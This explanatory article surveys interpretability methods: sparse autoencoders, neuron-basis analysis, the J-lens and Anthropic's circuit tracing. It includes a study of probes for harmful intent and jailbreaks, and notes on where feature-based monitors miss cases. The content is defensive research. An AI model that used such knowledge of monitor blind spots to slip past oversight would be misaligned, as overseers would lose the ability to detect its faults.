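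Suppose k is 1 and the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of x with its direction. The scores for (3, 4) are 3, 4 and 5, so the encoder keeps only "moving house" and the reconstruction is exact. For (3, 5) the scores are 3, 5 and 5.8, and the reconstruction is (3.48, 4.64). The remainder, (−0.48, 0.36), is not assigned to any feature. Real autoencoders leave such a remainder on nearly every token.

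Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over stronger algorithms partly because a stronger one might recover concepts that the language model itself cannot read from its activations. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

Some features also stop activating altogether during training, which wastes part of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by using better initial weights and an extra loss term that gets dead features to activate again.

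### How features get their labels

The features a sparse autoencoder learns are numbered directions with no labels, and there are too many to interpret by hand. Researchers instead show a language model texts that activate a feature and ask it to describe what the texts have in common. To test this description, they give it alone to a language model, ask the model to predict the feature's activations on new text, and correlate the predictions with the real values. Bricken and colleagues used 540 predictions per feature.

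A label can pass this test even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every case where the feature is active, but it also covers many where it is inactive. Someone using this label to debug a model would expect the feature to have effects on prompts where it does nothing.

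Average label scores can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, point out that a dictionary could have an excellent average score because most of its features are easy to interpret but almost never activate, while a few uninterpretable features account for nearly all activations. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it activates.

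### From a one-layer model to Claude and GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of the transformer's recorded activations, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. Anthropic's chatbot Claude labeled the features and helped test them.

Their best-documented feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was high. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The feature was spread across many neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

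The researchers chose that example for its clarity, so the results for ordinary features matter more. One of them scored a sample for interpretability without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. The median score for features was 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which meant the scorer could not form a hypothesis. Claude also used its own descriptions of features and neurons to predict which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Apart from features for single tokens, they couldn't make much sense of what it found. This suggests that the original features reflected something the model had learned and not just patterns in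 the text.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling, and extracted millions of features. The developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted several related to flattery on his blog, including one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. Anthropic also amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. They reported that only 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary ever activated.

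These results showed that the method worked on commercial models. But finding millions of features with plausible labels doesn't show that they account for what the model computes, and the 2024 measurements already gave reasons to doubt that they do.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

To measure what an autoencoder's reconstruction loses, researchers substitute it for a layer's real activations, run the later layers on it, and check how much worse the model predicts text. A common score compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and gives the percentage that the reconstruction avoids. The 4,096-feature dictionary scored 79% on the one-layer model, and the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%.

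Gao and colleagues distrust that figure because zeroing the residual stream of a large model damages it so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as badly as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, and got 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. By this measure, the features miss whatever GPT-4 gained from the other 90%, which could easily include a rare or subtle fault.

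More features would help, but OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or even trillions. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Many of the features they found activated with no clear pattern.

### Features that depend on how they were found

A program's variables do not change when a programmer opens a different debugger. Learned features do change with the autoencoder, in several ways.

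The features found depend partly on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, a feature often splits into narrower ones. One of the larger dictionaries for a one-layer model had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. The method doesn't determine whether the model has one concept here or a hundred.

A general feature can also unexpectedly fail to activate where a more specific one does, a problem related to feature absorption. The Arabic feature failed to activate on the prefix *al-*, Arabic's definite article, because another feature covered it. Switching off the Arabic feature to remove Arabic from a model's output would not affect those cases, and a monitor that tracked only that feature would miss them.

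The random starting weights also affect which features a sparse autoencoder learns. The title of a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Bricken and colleagues had found a more encouraging result. They trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a feature for Arabic script whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the matching feature from the first model. Both results can be true, because a clear, useful concept may reappear in every dictionary while much of the rest varies. A practical precaution is to train more than one dictionary before blaming a failure on a particular feature.

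The choice of training text can determine whether a dictionary captures the relevant behaviour. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kissane and others of the feature through which a chat model refuses requests. The feature emerged from the model's activations on chat-formatted text but not from its activations on web text, possibly because web pages contain few examples of a chatbot declining to help. Anyone investigating a faulty refusal would therefore need an autoencoder trained on conversations. More generally, investigators would need to know something about a fault before choosing the training text.

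Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using a transformer built so that every MLP output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list of 8,192. A sparse autoencoder of the same size could in principle recover that list exactly, but a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, came closer in every configuration tested. The autoencoder had the easier task because its input was the output it had to rebuild, and this apparently let it find other sparse descriptions that fitted well without matching the real parts. Some researchers who trace circuits had already switched to transcoders, including cross-layer ones, by 2025.

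### The test at Google DeepMind

By early 2025, Smith and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that good features should help with a task people already cared about, and they chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt.

The model was Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. The training set of 4,046 prompts mixed harmful and harmless requests and included jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. It also included harmful-looking text in innocent settings, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks absent from training. The researchers expected the features to do best on this unfamiliar set. A classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns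 in the training data than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every entry of the residual stream.

The opposite happened. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the residual stream | 1.0 | 0.999 |
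| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| One feature | Could not fit even the training set | Much worse in most cases |

Further training of the autoencoder on chat data helped, but closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and can't tell them apart. The dictionary may lack the relevant directions or represent them badly. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have failed.

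The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued this last point in a public exchange with the team. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few human-readable concepts, and there had never been a strong reason to expect that they would. This is a fair objection to the results for small sets of features, but it doesn't explain the loss of 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts, where an ordinary linear probe used the whole reconstruction. In that case, the autoencoder discarded information that the model had.

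Other groups got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used features did best on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that vanished once they found a strong enough baseline.

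Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on them but kept them as a tool. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes how the team later gave up the goal of complete reverse engineering for problems where it could measure progress with existing models.

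### When nobody knows what to look for

A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already suspect the property it looks for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains the mixed evidence on sparse autoencoders. The tasks on which sparse autoencoders did worse than other methods, such as detecting a given concept or steering a model towards it, all specify the concept in advance, while the tasks on which they did well involve listing concepts that nobody has named yet.

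In one of their examples, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers clicked, and labelled them. The resulting hypotheses held up statistically more often than those from several other methods, including asking a language model directly. Another study applied the approach to human ratings of chatbot answers, the kind of data that companies use to train their models. It found that raters tended to favour toxic responses and to mark down answers that stressed environmental sustainability. This is useful for debugging because it identifies a possible source of bad behaviour in the training data before anyone has found a prompt that triggers it. However, Movva led both studies, so they are not independent support for the argument.

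Unreliable features do less harm when researchers use them to suggest hypotheses than when they use them as detectors. A feature that misses some examples of a concept may still suggest that concept to a researcher, who can then label the texts for it directly and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder.

In the DeepMind experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues inspected the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one for question marks. All the questions in their data were in the harmless set, so a classifier could have scored well by relying on punctuation. They corrected the data before the comparison, which also kept the linear probe from relying on punctuation. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports finding such accidental patterns with simpler methods too. The case for using features to discover problems therefore depends on whether they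 reveal them more quickly or more often than simpler methods do, and few studies have measured that.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovery. He sees more promise in cases where the researcher knows of a fault but cannot train a probe for it because no available data isolates it.

Work in 2026 has made the search for unknown problems more practical. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe the usual procedure, in which researchers find a transcript with worrying behaviour and then look at which features were active in it. A standard autoencoder produces a separate list of features for every token, so one transcript can yield millions of activations, many of them about syntax or word choice.

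Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, make a simple change. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train the autoencoder on the average:

x̄ = (1/T) Σ_t x_t

where T is the number of tokens in the turn. Details that vary from token to token largely cancel out, while anything that persists through the turn remains. With k set to 128, a whole answer gets 128 features, however long it is.

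They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one transcript, the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary autoencoder's main features were about digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged one had a feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", although no one had marked the answer as wrong or specified that wrong answers were of interest. In another conversation, the model went from refusing requests to producing repetitive nonsense over 14 turns. The turn-averaged features led back to jailbreak attempts in earlier turns, whereas the ordinary ones led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", a data format.

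The researchers chose the number puzzle for its contrast, but a broader test gave a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared lists of features for 2,000 held-out turns and judged the turn-averaged list the more complete description 79.7% of the time. When it had to use the features to pick the right text out of ten, it succeeded in 73.9% of cases with the turn-averaged list and 95% with the ordinary one, since ordinary features often reveal particular words. In both tests, a language model judged labels that a language model had written. Turn averaging also scored higher for completeness on a separate measure based on text similarity, but by a smaller margin.

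Averaging limits tracing because a turn-averaged autoencoder can't reconstruct the activations at individual tokens. When Der and colleagues tried this, the error was larger than if they had predicted zero everywhere. The autoencoder can therefore suggest that an answer is evasive or wrong, but it can't show at which word the model went wrong. Finding that word still requires token-level components, which don't have to come from a learned dictionary. As Der and colleagues note, Arora and others showed in 2026 that circuit tracing also works directly on the model's neurons.

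## Reading the model's own neurons

In 2023, an OpenAI project used one language model to describe the neurons of another and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in a modern model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

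If that is right, engineers could do much of their debugging without learned features. They have to train a sparse autoencoder first, its features depend on how they trained it, and it leaves part of nearly every activation unexplained. Neurons are already in the model, and together they account for everything an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. But people may not be able to interpret neurons, and interpreting them may not explain what the model does.

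### How a gated neuron works

A neuron in GPT-2 compares the residual stream with one pattern and applies a fixed function to the result. Most recent language models use gated neurons, which compare the stream with two patterns and multiply the results. If x is the residual stream after rescaling, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds a × w to the stream. The gate vector g, the up-projection vector u and the output vector w are weights, so they are the same for every input. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Some invented readings show the effect:

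| g · x | SiLU(g · x) | u · x | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.3 |

When the gate reading is negative, the neuron's activation is close to zero. When the gate is open, the sign of the activation depends on u · x, so the same neuron can add a large multiple of w in one context and a large multiple of −w in another. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles and often describe them separately, as in Cammarata's 90% figure, which is a percentage of poles rather than neurons.

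A researcher can read a neuron from its input side, by collecting texts that activate it strongly, or from its output side, by working out which tokens its output vector w, or −w, makes more likely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example where the two readings differ. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have almost nothing in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name John, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, and a researcher who looked up the tokens for w would misread it.

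The companion post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Steering a model means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour, and a neuron does this by itself whenever the right context appears.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

Debugging with neurons is practical only if a behaviour depends on a manageable number of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 contrast pairs, kept those at the top, and set all the others to their average activations. On 40 new pairs they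 then measured how much of the logit difference D survived:

faithfulness = (D with only the circuit − D with all neurons ablated) / (D in the full model − D with all neurons ablated)

With about 200 neurons, the result was close to 1. Ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the effect. Attention heads remained active in both tests, so the 200 neurons are only the MLP part of the mechanism.

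Earlier studies had concluded that circuits of neurons were far larger than circuits of learned features. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices. One was to represent neurons by the MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. As in the residual stream, a concept need not correspond to a single entry of that vector. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

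The studies had also ranked components with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several steps between two activation values. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model. The copy freezes parts of each nonlinear step at their values for the current input. For example, it treats SiLU(z) as z times a constant. With this ranking, circuits made of neurons did as well as circuits of the same size made of sparse autoencoder features. The final tests used the original model, so the simplification could have produced a poor ranking but not a false score.

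Choosing between "is" and "are" takes far fewer neurons than predicting ordinary text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons ordinary text needs in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in this model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on every forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

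That experiment left one expert alone, a shared one that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, included it and found that the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought the requirement down to 12%. The same study tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

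| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These figures are consistent with the circuit of 200, because most of the 286,000 neurons presumably do much the same on both prompts of a contrast pair. Someone can therefore ignore them when tracing a known failure, but not when searching for unknown faults. A small rise in average loss is also weak evidence that the discarded activations don't matter, because a rare behaviour could depend on them and barely affect the average.

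### Describing what activates a neuron

Automated methods describe neurons much as they describe learned features. For Llama 3.1 8B, researchers had a language model write 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron. They kept the description that best helped a second model, trained for the purpose, predict the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues used these descriptions to interpret their circuits.

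Newer systems run experiments before settling on a description. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that writes 12 prompts that should activate a unit and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them all, and revises its hypothesis when the results contradict it. They tested it mostly on sparse autoencoder features, but also on neurons in specially trained models. A standard method had labelled one feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature activated mostly on informal French phrasing.

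A revised description ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model ran the agent. This is less impressive than it looks because each original was compared with up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time.

Tigges and colleagues also used agents to write descriptions. In one of several checks, a judge model that saw only a neuron's description distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the judge only has to rule out random text. The label "American places" would pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, but it would lead readers to expect that the neuron also responds to Texas.

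In another, harder test, they removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that a model had estimated token by token from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, a model could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

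Tigges and colleagues also used a neuron's connections to examine how many functions it has. They grouped its activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons drove them and how later neurons used the output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others did not, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

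### Why the verdict changed

Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The essay attributes the low figures of 2023 to weak tools and older network designs, and argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence for superposition.

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers first studied polysemantic neurons. The best-known of these neurons responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements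 to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same.

The essay also tests what happens when a network has too few neurons. In the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, unrelated inputs then shared space. But when Cammarata trained versions of the improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises another of the essay's claims, that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons the network already had. If that holds in language models too, some of the success attributed to learned features was due to the neurons they copied.

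Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the odd combinations that remain in language models. In this process, a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its two triggers were unrelated.

Other work offers some evidence that old architectures are part of the problem. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. This fits Cammarata's account of early networks, but it fits equally well with neurons being a poor choice in general. The retraining experiment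 is better evidence because it changed the architecture while keeping size and data fixed, but it used an image classifier, and a chatbot's neurons are involved in much more varied tasks.

### The J-lens and the output side

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, addressed three objections to using neurons: a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Their answers depend on a tool for reading what a neuron adds.

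The logit lens works badly in earlier layers, because it ignores what the layers that follow would do to a vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's models, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for that. It estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, on average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

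Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. To read a vector, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and uses the model's output matrix to convert it into token scores.

Suppose a neuron writes the vector (1, 0), and the output matrix represents "John" by (0, 1). The logit lens takes their dot product and gets 0. If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9) on average, the J-lens gets 0.9 and lists "John" among the neuron's effects.

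Reading neurons in this way, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. To answer the objection about layers, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A researcher tracing a decision can therefore compare neurons from distant layers without translating between them. Facts did turn out to be distributed, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

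The 1% figure needs careful interpretation because the network's design guarantees some consistency on the output side. A neuron has only one output vector, w, so whatever activates it, it can only add more or less of w or −w. The experiment also shows that these vectors rarely read as mixtures of unrelated concepts.

The lens describes vectors in single tokens, although many concepts take several, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. The paper that introduced it also found that the lens misses most of what a model represents in its activations. Because the lens averages over many contexts, it barely detects effects that occur only in unusual ones, which makes it less useful for tracing rare failures.

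### What counts as one thing

The neuron for John responds to unrelated topics and promotes one word. Whether it has a single meaning depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five definitions in use, and a neuron can meet one and fail another. A unit may count as having one meaning because the inputs that activate it belong together, because it reliably detects a concept, because a short description covers its behaviour, because it has one causal role, or because nobody can split it into smaller parts.

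The 2026 studies use different measures. Cammarata judges a neuron's main job, Tigges and colleagues count causal roles, and Shone and Dunlap count concepts in the output. Their results agree in direction, but none of them confirms another's number. Cammarata's essay recommends treating the 90% figure as a rough guide, because it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with decisions such as whether related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Errors in the tools can also distort the figure by making a neuron seem to have more jobs than it does. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding words. Cammarata then noticed that in many of those texts the next word was "boat".

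Neuron descriptions fit weak activations less well than strong ones, and this is the most serious gap for debugging. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that their descriptions fit these activations best. The largest contributions to an answer probably come from activations in those ranges. But when two answers are nearly tied, many weak contributions together may determine which one the model gives, and failures often happen in such cases.

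The choice of test text also matters, because a description that holds on ordinary documents may fail on the inputs that make a model misbehave. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

### Controls and interests

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using the standard statistics of the time, found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that most kinds of interpretability method, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. When a method does this, its explanations of trained networks are weak evidence of how those networks work.

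Bricken and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling their model's weights. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline, which addresses the different question of whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

Mixture-of-experts models need one more control. inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts look very selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not repeated the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends less on the token's identity.

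Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because its products are worth more if customers believe models are understandable. Cammarata is an author of both the essay and the technical paper. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, had reported sparse circuits of neurons months earlier, so the general conclusion doesn't rest on Goodfire alone. The 90% estimate comes only from Goodfire, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

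### Neurons compared with trained tools

Neurons can be compared with other methods on practical tasks without settling the argument over definitions. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons that looked relevant to a task, based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

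The detection result resembles what Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found for sparse autoencoders. Like learned features, neurons are most useful when nobody has labels yet, but using them doesn't require training a dictionary.

### From readable neurons to an explained behaviour

We may not be able to understand a model's behaviour even if we can read nearly every neuron. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their method returned 257 neurons for this one question. They hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer in the way the label implied. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

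By changing the strength of just one neuron in the capital group, Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. This result is useful for debugging because the neuron's label predicted what the intervention would do. But the method also judged 234 neurons important besides the 23. Arora and colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so researchers need reliable ways to group them and describe the groups.

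Other critics of Goodfire's essay go further. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. "Hunch" is too dismissive now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements, and Hilton's percentage is more a figure of speech than a measurement. Their objection still applies to explaining a model's behaviour from its parts. A reverse engineer who knows what every variable in a program stands for still has to work out how the program uses them, and a question about Dallas involves only a very short computation.

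## Tracing one answer through the network

To explain an answer, a researcher needs to know how the neurons or features that matter for it acted on one another, as well as which ones they are. The researcher can then work backward like Zeller's programmer, who found the wrong array size by moving from each value to whatever had produced it. Anthropic published the best-known method for this, circuit tracing, in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

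The method takes one prompt and one output token and produces an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are mainly the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. Each arrow from one node to another has a number that measures how much the first directly contributed to the second.

### Building the graph

MLP layers make these numbers hard to calculate. A feature from a sparse autoencoder usually combines a great many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so one feature's effect on a later one depends on whatever else is active. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda got around this by training transcoders to imitate whole MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

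a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it shrinks strong activations less than the simple penalty in early sparse autoencoders did.

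A cross-layer transcoder's features can write to many layers, which shortens the graph because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but follows the model's steps less closely. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also strengthened each other, which the shorter graph doesn't show.

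The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 5-million-feature transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor.

A *replacement model* uses the transcoder's estimates in place of every MLP output. The best one chose the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. The original was an 18-layer research model, not Haiku, and the test covered only tokens that it predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Including easier tokens would presumably have raised the score.

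The researchers correct the replacement model for each prompt, because a trace through a model that gives a different answer would be useless for debugging. They run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and the divisors used in its rescaling steps, and hold these fixed in the replacement model. They also add an error term to each estimated MLP output, equal to the real output minus the estimate. The corrected version, called the *local replacement model*, reproduces every activation and logit on that prompt. But the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

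Once the attention patterns are fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

contribution = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w_s→t measures how well the source's output, after passing through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, matches the pattern that the target reads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has three inputs, with invented numbers:

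| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to 5. If that sum exceeds the threshold, it is the feature's activation. The researcher can trace the first two contributions further back, but not the error term, which has no inputs and no interpretation.

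Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, and an algorithm prunes them. It ignores signs, converts each node's incoming contributions into shares that add up to 1, and multiplies the shares along each path. In the invented case, "Dallas" supplies 72% of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies half the input to a "say Austin" feature, and that feature supplies 60% of the input to Austin's logit, this path has a strength of 0.72 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.22. With A as the matrix of shares, the sum over all paths between every pair of nodes is

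B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This removes roughly nine nodes in ten, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

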